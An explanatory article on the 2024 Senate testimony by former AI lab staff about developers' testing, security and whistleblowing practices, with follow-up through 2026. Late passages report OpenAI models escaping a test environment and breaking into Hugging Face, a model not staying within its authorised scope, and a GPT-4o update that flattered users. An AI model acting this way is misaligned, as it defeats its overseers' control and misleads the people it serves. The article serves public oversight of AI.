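# Senate testimony by former AI lab staff on developers' safety practices

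## How former staff came to testify, and who spoke in September 2024

On 17 September 2024, four former employees or board members of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies testified under oath at a United States Senate hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Two came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Meta. They described how these companies tested and guarded their systems and how they treated employees who worked on safety. Until then, senators had heard about these matters mostly from executives. The hearing was held by the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, a bipartisan panel that can question witnesses and draft bills but cannot make rules on its own. Other former staff testified on similar matters in 2025 and 2026.

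### What Sam Altman had promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared before the same subcommittee on 16 May 2023 (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023), six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman wrote that before releasing each new version of its models, OpenAI tested it extensively, asked outside experts for feedback, trained it further on people's ratings of its answers and put monitoring in place. His example was GPT-4, the company's newest model, which OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving before release. Outside specialists had tried to draw harmful output from it, a practice known as red teaming, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had done a preliminary check of whether it could take certain actions on its own. Altman also wrote that the company kept strict security controls, some of them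 to stop insiders from copying a model.

He said it was vital that companies working on the most powerful models test them internally and externally before release and publish the results. He also suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above some capability threshold.

Altman seems to have promised independent audits aloud but not in his written statement. At the 2024 hearing Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held him to the spoken version, reading back a sentence in which external experts carry out "detailed reviews and independent audits" (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). The matching passage of the written statement mentions only "feedback", and the word "audit" appears in the statement only in connection with security controls.

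In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model); and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. No law enforces these promises. David Evan Harris, the witness who had worked at Meta, told the subcommittee that he had seen very little clear progress on them. He named no company or broken promise in his spoken remarks, so his statement is best read as the impression of someone who follows the field.

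### The board crisis and the exit agreements

Altman also assured the senators in 2023 that a nonprofit board governed OpenAI. He wrote that its directors owed their duty to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), not to investors. Most directors were independent, and the independent ones held no shares. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

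On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. Within five days Altman was back, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, was leaving the board.

The episode weakens what Altman had told the senators about the structure, since the board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. It does not settle whether the directors were right about him. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". At the hearing, Hawley reminded her of a statement from earlier that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She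 offered to elaborate as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and said one process she had in mind was the joint OpenAI and Microsoft board for approving releases.

William Saunders, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, testified that the company gave every departing employee a restrictive non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI, and anyone who signed could not tell others that they had done so. Saunders had been given the agreement himself.

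Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and so put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who argue for new legislation, say that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders signed it, and the full text is an appendix to *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments, and none to share it with the public. They said that until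 governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But they said confidentiality agreements stop staff from speaking to anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved no illegal act.

They asked the companies to accept four principles:

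- to make and enforce no agreement against criticism of the company over risk, and to take away no one's vested money for such criticism;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism, so long as staff protect trade secrets;
- to refrain from retaliation against people who make risk-related confidential information public after other routes have failed.

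Employers will find the last of these the hardest to accept, and the signatories qualified it. They wrote that staff should remain free to speak publicly until a proper anonymous channel exists, and that once it does, staff should use it before going public.

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both of Massachusetts, wrote to Altman, citing a June 2024 *New York Times* report on the insiders' warnings and quoting his testimony about testing and publication.

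### How a Senate hearing works

Each witness files written testimony beforehand and then speaks for a few minutes. On 17 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, swore in the four witnesses and later entered their full written statements into the record. Harris's statement fills 17 pages and Mitchell's more than 20, so much of their sworn testimony never came up at the hearing.

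Seven senators then questioned the witnesses in five-minute rounds. A vote elsewhere in the building interrupted them, and Hawley chaired for a while when Blumenthal left. Senator John Kennedy spent his time trying to establish what watermarks and licences are, and cut Harris short more than once. Much of the detail on whistleblowing and on promotion inside the companies came out only because Blumenthal returned for a second, looser round, when few colleagues were competing for time.

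Knowingly lying under oath is a crime, but sworn testimony can still be second-hand. That matters in this hearing because some witnesses had promised their former employers confidentiality. Blumenthal asked Toner what she had meant by fragile guardrails, and acknowledged that there were limits on what she could discuss. She replied with two incidents that the press had already reported, one of which happened after she had left the board. Although she was under oath, the only parts of her answer that anyone can check are those journalists had published. She may well have known more about the earlier incident. Margaret Mitchell, the witness from Google, said she had had to teach herself when speaking out would breach a non-disclosure agreement, since nobody inside a company explains it. Senators could not tell from the testimony what the four witnesses were leaving out.

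After a hearing, members may send the witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, and the answers become part of the official record. Research!America's *Questions for the Record (QFRs)* (2026), a guide from a research advocacy group, explains that members use them to ask for detail or documents that the live session had no time for. Altman answered a set in 2023, and OpenAI links to them from its copy of his testimony. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I*, the printed record of the subcommittee's hearing of 12 September 2023, includes written answers from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

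No answers to written questions have surfaced from the four insiders. As late as August 2026, the hearing's official page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), carried only their four written statements, and the printed record does not appear to be out. Senate printing is slow, and the record of the subcommittee's April 2024 hearing on election deepfakes, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), took more than a year. The committee may therefore have written questions and answers that it has not published. For now, the public evidence consists of the statements and the transcript.

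### What the senators wanted, and whom they chose

In Senator Richard Blumenthal's announcement, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the two senators said they wanted to explore guardrails that would protect consumers from AI's harms and to hear about experts' firsthand experience in the industry. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they had seen where the companies did well and where they fell short, and could speak to the need for enforceable rules. He and Hawley had already outlined such rules in a September 2023 framework, which would create an independent oversight body, make companies liable for harm, and require developers of high-risk AI to hold licences and disclose information. Blumenthal asked the panel how to strengthen the framework.

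Hawley said that executives had come to the subcommittee with rosy predictions and a financial interest in them, and that the senators would now start to test those promises against testimony from people who lacked "quite the vested interest".

The witnesses had interests of their own. Harris had helped to write two California bills on election deepfakes that were awaiting the governor's signature. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University policy institute, and has continued to advise Congress. CSET (2026) reports that she testified to the full Judiciary Committee in April 2026 on China's theft of American technology. Mitchell spoke for herself, but her employer, Hugging Face, hosts models that other people build, and Harris criticised it at the hearing for some of them. The senators invited no current employee and no company representative,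 so nobody on the panel was there to dispute what was said about OpenAI, Google or Meta.

Blumenthal also said that all four had left their companies out of concern about safety, but only Saunders testified to that. Saunders wrote that he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Toner lost her seat in the board crisis. Harris wrote that he worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023 (Harris, 2024, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*), and at the hearing he gave no reason for leaving. Mitchell wrote that she joined Google in 2016 and started its Ethical AI team (Mitchell, 2024, *Written Testimony*). Google dismissed her in February 2021, and she was at Hugging Face by July 2023 (Mitchell, 2023, *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell*).

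These dates limit what each witness could know.

| Witness | Company and role | Left | Could know at first hand | Had to learn from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | OpenAI: member of the nonprofit board from 2021 | November 2023 | What executives told the board and how far it could oversee them | OpenAI's conduct since, including the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 |
| William Saunders | OpenAI: technical staff for three years, on the team researching how to control advanced AI | February 2024 | Internal security, release deadlines, resources for his team, the exit agreement | Testing of GPT-4o and of o1, which OpenAI announced days before the hearing |
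| David Evan Harris | Facebook and Meta: Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams, from 2018 | 2023 | How Meta ran and rewarded work on elections and AI ethics | Staffing at other companies, and at Meta since he left |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google: research scientist and founder of the Ethical AI team, from 2016 | February 2021 | How Google documented its models and whom it promoted | Google's chatbots and everything else it has built since |

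Mitchell's evidence was more than three years old and predated ChatGPT. The promotion system she described, which rewarded product launches, may have continued after she left, but her testimony cannot establish that it did. Saunders's knowledge was seven months old and covered the period in which OpenAI built and released GPT-4. He told senators that o1 could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, but OpenAI announced that model after he left.

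### What the witnesses asked for

Toner proposed six measures that she called light-touch, and the other witnesses supported most of them. The last three items below came from Saunders and Harris.

- **Transparency:** developers of high-stakes systems should disclose their training data, safety tests, internal use and incidents. Mitchell and Saunders also asked for mandatory disclosure.
- **Research:** the government should fund work on measuring AI systems and making them safe. Mitchell wanted grants for studying how training data shapes a model's behaviour.
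- **Outside audits:** a federal authority could license the auditors. Saunders asked for third-party testing before and after release, with shared results.
- **Whistleblower protection:** Saunders and Mitchell asked for this too, Saunders with a named contact point in government.
- **Technical expertise in government:** Toner stressed faster hiring, Harris better pay and more money for the federal AI Safety Institute.
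- **Liability:** the law should settle who answers for harm that AI causes. Harris wanted companies held liable for their products.
- **Licensing and oversight:** Harris asked for licensing and registration of AI companies and their systems, Saunders for an independent oversight body.
- **Provenance:** AI-made content should carry marks of its origin that are hard to remove (Harris).
- **No exemption for open-weight models**, which anyone can download and nobody can recall (Harris).

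Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that could take effect quickly or slowly as the technology advances. Saunders favoured a similar design, in which extra duties begin once tests find a dangerous capability. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an observer's account from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), lists whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight as recurring requests.

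Altman himself had asked for several items on the list in 2023, notably outside testing before release and some form of licensing. The witnesses disagreed with him about how far anyone should trust the companies in the meantime.

The witnesses disagreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Saunders estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare. Mitchell doubted that "human-level intelligence" meant anything definite and preferred models built for specific tasks. Harris, a sociologist by training, had attended conferences of researchers who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and found that they wanted the same laws he already wanted for deepfakes and bias. The clearest policy dispute was over open models. Mitchell described a range from fully closed to fully open,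 with the choice depending on each model's foreseeable misuse. Harris thought that developers who release a model's weights cannot take them back and should face the same law as everyone else.

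## OpenAI's testing before release

William Saunders told the subcommittee that OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, but had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor" when testing its own. In the second round of questions, he said the company would tell customers that a product would ship by a certain date and only then decide how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics".

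Saunders worked at the company for three years, so his account is first-hand evidence of a habit. But he did not tie it to a particular launch, so nobody can check it against a release date. Helen Toner's written statement was more guarded. She wrote that "in some companies" launch dates dictate how much safety work staff can fit in beforehand, and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She argued that a release should instead wait until the model meets a definite safety standard. Outsiders can check the evidence on three models. Toner raised GPT-4 and GPT-4o when Senator Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, and Saunders raised o1 in his opening statement.

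### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body for approving releases. Toner called it a great idea, but testified that Microsoft, while planning the launch of GPT-4, had released the model to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.

Toner was an OpenAI director at the time, but she did not hear of the release from Sam Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, lists the India test among the things Altman failed to tell the directors. Another director, Tasha McCauley, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet relaying a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation. Toner could therefore speak first-hand about what the directors were not told, but she relied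 on others for information about the release itself.

Hagey also reports a more direct complaint. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Toner did not mention this at the hearing, although Senator Hawley asked her about inaccurate information Altman had given the board.

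Microsoft's replies changed over time. In February 2023 its new Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it was in love with him, and Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true, but the statement didn't specify which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

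In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times*, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and Kokotajlo said colleagues had told him that the safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft denied this, but has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, as Madhyamam reports. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the Bing test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *Times* article.

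Microsoft has admitted which model it used in the Indian test, and several insiders agree that the test went ahead without the safety board's approval. Microsoft wrote in a description of its safety policies that the board reviews models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and that GPT-4 had gone through this process. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the Indian test, but then the process did not work as Microsoft described.

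Microsoft released the model, which weakens the case as evidence that OpenAI put speed first. According to the *New Yorker*, OpenAI advised against the test. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft of the risks of building its unreleased model into Bing. OpenAI's failure came afterwards, when the incident was "kind of completely ignored", as Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, described it. Toner had offered the incident as an example of a guardrail failing when money was at stake, and it supports that point strongly. It lends less support to Saunders's charge, which was about OpenAI's own choices.

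### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Toner testified that OpenAI knew Google's event might upstage it, and that people inside the company had raised concerns that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments. She had left the board six months before the launch, and she presented this as something others had reported.

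The main report was a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, in which three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol to meet the GPT-4o launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol, called the Preparedness Framework, was OpenAI's own set of rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release them. OpenAI had adopted it in December 2023, and GPT-4o was the first major occasion to use it.

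Under the original framework, OpenAI scored a model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. It would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI completed this testing for GPT-4o in one week, despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

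Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to do more safety work.

The other, a member of the preparedness team, spoke anonymously and gave more detail. Realising that time would be short, he had agreed a fallback plan in April with the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the test scores and advises the leadership,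 that there would be little time to analyse them. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

The two sides largely agree on the facts, and Fortune's (2024) figure of nine days of testing changes little. They disagree about whether so short a test was adequate, though even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass. OpenAI could also point to work outside that week. It wrote in a May 2024 safety update that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the model's risks through red teaming.

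OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card, its report on the tests and the risks they found, in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. It rated the model's overall risk as medium because of a borderline result on persuasion, and OpenAI's rules allowed release at that level. Ten days after the hearing, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days before the launch and had no time to double-check their results. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, a later analysis found that GPT-4o had exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If the sources are right, the rushed testing missed a result that longer testing would have caught. Of the witnesses' examples, this one best supports their claim, since OpenAI's representative accepted most of it and Held promised more time in future.

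### o1 and biological weapons

On 12 September 2024, five days before the hearing, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering. Saunders called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had no inside knowledge of the tests, and his wording closely follows the o1 system card, which OpenAI published with the announcement.

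OpenAI reported in the card that it had tested the models in several ways. In one test, specialists with doctorates compared the models' answers to long questions about biological threats with answers from human experts. OpenAI rated o1 medium for weapons risk, which meant that the model could meaningfully help experts create a known threat. A high rating meant that a model could help someone with only basic training do so, or help an expert devise a new threat. OpenAI judged the risk limited because the experts already knew a great deal. It added that the models could not enable non-experts to create such a threat, because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skill.

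Saunders told the senators about the finding but left out these limits. He was right that o1 was a first, at least among OpenAI's models, since GPT-4o had scored low in this category a month before. But o1 is an awkward example of OpenAI neglecting testing, because the company looked for the capability, found it, and published the result on the day of the announcement. Saunders instead used the case to argue that without rigorous testing developers "might miss this kind of dangerous capability", and that OpenAI might do so with future models. The o1 card can't confirm or refute this, because a published finding doesn't show what a hurried test overlooked.

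### Was Altman's assurance accurate?

Hawley read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony. In it, Altman said that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems at all levels, and he promised extensive testing and independent audits before any release. Hawley then asked Toner, "In your experience, is that accurate?"

"I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," Toner replied, according to Hendrix's transcript. She raised the questions of how much is enough, who decides, and what incentives drive the decision. After a company puts a commitment in writing, she said, its practical meaning depends on many smaller decisions, such as who sees which information and when. A safety team might help shape a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before the launch deadline, with instructions to make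 it as good as it can. Toner said she was describing the industry, not specific incidents at OpenAI, though her second example resembles the *Post*'s account of GPT-4o.

According to Toner's reply, Altman told the senators nothing false in that passage, a milder criticism than some reports of the hearing implied. But he had promised little there, since "extensive testing" could describe both six months of work on GPT-4 and one week on GPT-4o. Toner did not separately address the phrase "independent audits", and Hawley did not press her on it.

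He asked next whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said that it depended entirely on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were correct, but said they might well be wrong, in which case she was "somewhat less concerned". In answer to a similar question, Saunders told Blumenthal that OpenAI was not ready for models that scored high under its own framework, such as one that could help novices make biological weapons. He said that anyone could still talk its existing systems into giving forbidden advice, which is known as jailbreaking.

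Toner liked the idea of the Preparedness Framework and commended OpenAI for introducing it, but she had doubts about its execution. She noted press reports that the company had moved the respected expert who ran the preparedness team to another role, and she worried about how much influence the team would have without him. OpenAI had reassigned the expert, Aleksander Madry, in July 2024.

### The Safety and Security Committee

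On 16 September 2024, the day before the hearing, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee, formed in May with Altman as a member, would become an independent board committee without him. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until its concerns were met. OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1.

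The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* mentioned this change alongside an agreement, reached a few weeks earlier, that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's new models before and after their release. Asked about the agreement at the hearing, Toner called it a great step forward in principle but said its success would depend on details such as how early the testers got access and to what. The institute and its British counterpart later tested o1 and published a joint report in December 2024.

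These changes addressed part of the witnesses' criticism. The committee has formal power to stop a launch and is outside the chief executive's direct influence, and outside testers gained access. But the committee's members are still OpenAI directors, and in Toner's experience the board had been unable to learn about an unapproved release from its own chief executive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that preserved the committee's authority. The following month, Kolter cited confidentiality in declining to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has used its authority.

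### Shorter tests and new rules in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days (summarised in TechBriefly, 2025). Testers had six months to review GPT-4, and they found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a successor to o1, had less than a week. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless" and said that tests had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

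In his Senate testimony, Altman cited the same six months of work on GPT-4 as his example of how OpenAI prepared a release. Two years later, the company was no longer working to that standard.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. This defence is plausible, since a programme can run in hours tests that took human evaluators weeks. It is less convincing for discoveries like the one made two months into the GPT-4 tests, because automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also tested o3 before its release. It wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would have drawn stronger performance from it.

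The company admitted a mistake of its own the same month. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too much, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it launched anyway because its other tests and trial users' reactions looked good. It concluded that this had been "the wrong call". Launching despite the testers' doubts is close to what Saunders had described, though no catastrophic risk was at stake.

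Also in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework. It reduced the four levels to two, high and critical. A model that reached high now needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached critical needed them during development as well. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, the area that had given GPT-4o its medium score, as a category that could hold back a release, and moved it to its usage policies. It also put more weight on automated tests that could keep pace with frequent releases. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had also dropped a general commitment to test versions of its models given extra training for a dangerous task, and had left this off its list of changes. Such tests show what a determined misuser could get out of a model.

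In the new clause most relevant to the witnesses' argument about competition, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even so, the clause makes OpenAI's rules depend partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor. Toner and Saunders had both told the senators that market pressure would push in that direction.

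OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 is evidence in its favour. The system could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. As a precaution, it still treated the system as having high capability in biology and chemistry and applied the stricter safeguards, including automated monitors to catch dangerous requests. Saunders had said OpenAI was unready for this kind of model. OpenAI did not delay the launch, so the precaution shows more about how it classified the risk than about how long it was willing to wait.

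### Releases held back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a locked-down test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models may have reached a risk category that required OpenAI, under its own policy, to pause their development. The 2024 testimony had dealt almost entirely with what happens before a model's public release, but a check at that point comes too late to prevent harm the model does during testing.

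On 7 August OpenAI said it was delaying the release of a new model, Astra, because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the delay alongside Altman's 2023 assurance about safety "at all levels", and wrote that many AI and security experts questioned the practices of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called the model its first to reach the critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations.

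Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had later dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. If the report is right, the test results overrode the launch date, whereas the launch date had determined how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

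This is the best evidence against treating Saunders's claim as permanently true of OpenAI. It does not refute what he said about his years there, and circumstances had changed considerably by September 2026. OpenAI was under scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack and had paused parts of its training more than once that summer. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have hurt the company in ways that releasing GPT-4o a week early did not. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the tests would have mattered without that pressure.

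### The three-year estimate

Toner's judgement of OpenAI depended on the pace of its research. Saunders told the subcommittee that a company could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. When Blumenthal asked for predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders added that it would probably take longer. Kokotajlo had gone further a few months earlier, telling the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 per cent.

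Saunders's main evidence was that OpenAI's new system had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. This overstated the result OpenAI had announced. A version of o1 with extra training in programming had entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' conditions and finished in the 49th percentile. It passed the gold threshold only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions for each problem, rather than the 50 that contestants had. In August 2025, eleven months after the hearing, an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score under the ordinary submission limit, so Saunders was right about where the technology was heading.

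Saunders's earliest date for AGI has not yet passed. OpenAI defines AGI as covering most economically valuable work, and by its own account it has not reached that point. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, six months after Saunders's date. That system would still cover only one occupation.

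Outside forecasters mostly expect a longer wait. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) put AGI at 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, requiring a system to outdo the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates are middle estimates, so they leave some chance that AGI arrives as early as 2027. The institute has said that, judging by recent results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

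## OpenAI's security and its disbanded alignment team

William Saunders said that OpenAI staff, himself included, could have stolen the company's most advanced models. He also said that OpenAI denied resources to the team researching how to control future models, a team he had worked on.

### Who could have taken GPT-4

In his written statement, Saunders said there were long periods when vulnerabilities "would have allowed me or hundreds of other engineers" to bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its best systems, including GPT-4. At the hearing he used the broader term "employees" instead of "engineers". He understandably did not describe the vulnerabilities in public, but he also gave no dates and did not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem before he left, and no senator asked him about either.

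Saunders's mention of GPT-4 narrows the dates of the exposure a little. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 after more than six months of evaluation, so it existed by the autumn of 2022. Saunders left in February 2024, so some of the exposure must have occurred between then and the autumn of 2022. Altman testified during that period, in May 2023, and gave an assurance about controls against insiders. Both men may have told the literal truth, since Saunders said that staff could get around the controls, not that there were none. But a senator reading Altman's statement would have assumed that the controls worked.

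Saunders gave his explanation in the second round of questions, when Blumenthal asked what the companies reward. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said OpenAI had a goal it called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt security measures that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. No other witness confirmed his access claim, though he was under oath and, as an engineer at the company, in a position to know. No theft of this kind has become public.

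### What a thief would gain

Training a leading model takes months and enormous amounts of computing, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without repeating any of that work. The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because OpenAI can watch how customers use its models, block those who misuse them and withdraw a faulty version only on computers it controls. With some further training, the thief can also remove much of the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

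Saunders argued that a developer learns what a new model can do by testing it, so for a while it holds a powerful system without knowing how dangerous that system is. He told Blumenthal that OpenAI would have to get security right first, so that nobody could steal such models "before we figure out what they can do". Blumenthal later asked whether regulation might put American companies at a disadvantage against China. Saunders answered that a foreign government might steal an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, leaving two countries afraid of each other's use of it. He did not think anyone could keep a lead without being very careful about security.

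That reply counters a common argument against regulation. Companies say they must move fast to stay ahead of China, but if they neglect security to save time, China may get the model too.

### The break-in of 2023

Two months before the hearing, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the article. Executives told staff in April 2023 and informed the board. Their reason for not telling the public was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023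 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The executives did not believe the hacker worked for a foreign government, as Fortune (2024) also reported. In May 2023, Altman described OpenAI's security to the senators and did not mention the break-in.

Unlike the thefts Saunders warned about, this break-in came from outside, and the hacker took conversations rather than a model. But each weakness makes the other more serious, because an outsider who took over the account of one of those hundreds of engineers might have gained the same access. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the Superalignment team with Saunders and whom OpenAI later fired, wrote to the board after the break-in that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, and said that it had dealt with the break-in and told the board before he joined.

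### OpenAI's answer and the later tightening

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Saunders's access claim directly. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), it wrote that it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT and had spent significantly on protecting its unreleased model weights from insiders. It listed strict access controls, simulated break-ins by staff and outsiders, and payments to people who report flaws. This list does not refute Saunders's complaint that engineers could bypass the controls.

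OpenAI's actions are better evidence. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. Silicon UK, in *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, linked the appointment to protection against cyberthreats. A year later the *Financial Times* reported much broader changes, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. OpenAI had introduced biometric checks, and it kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, to prevent model weights from leaking. During the development of o1, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues who were also cleared for it.

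OpenAI began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up the effort after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach, City AM reported in *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

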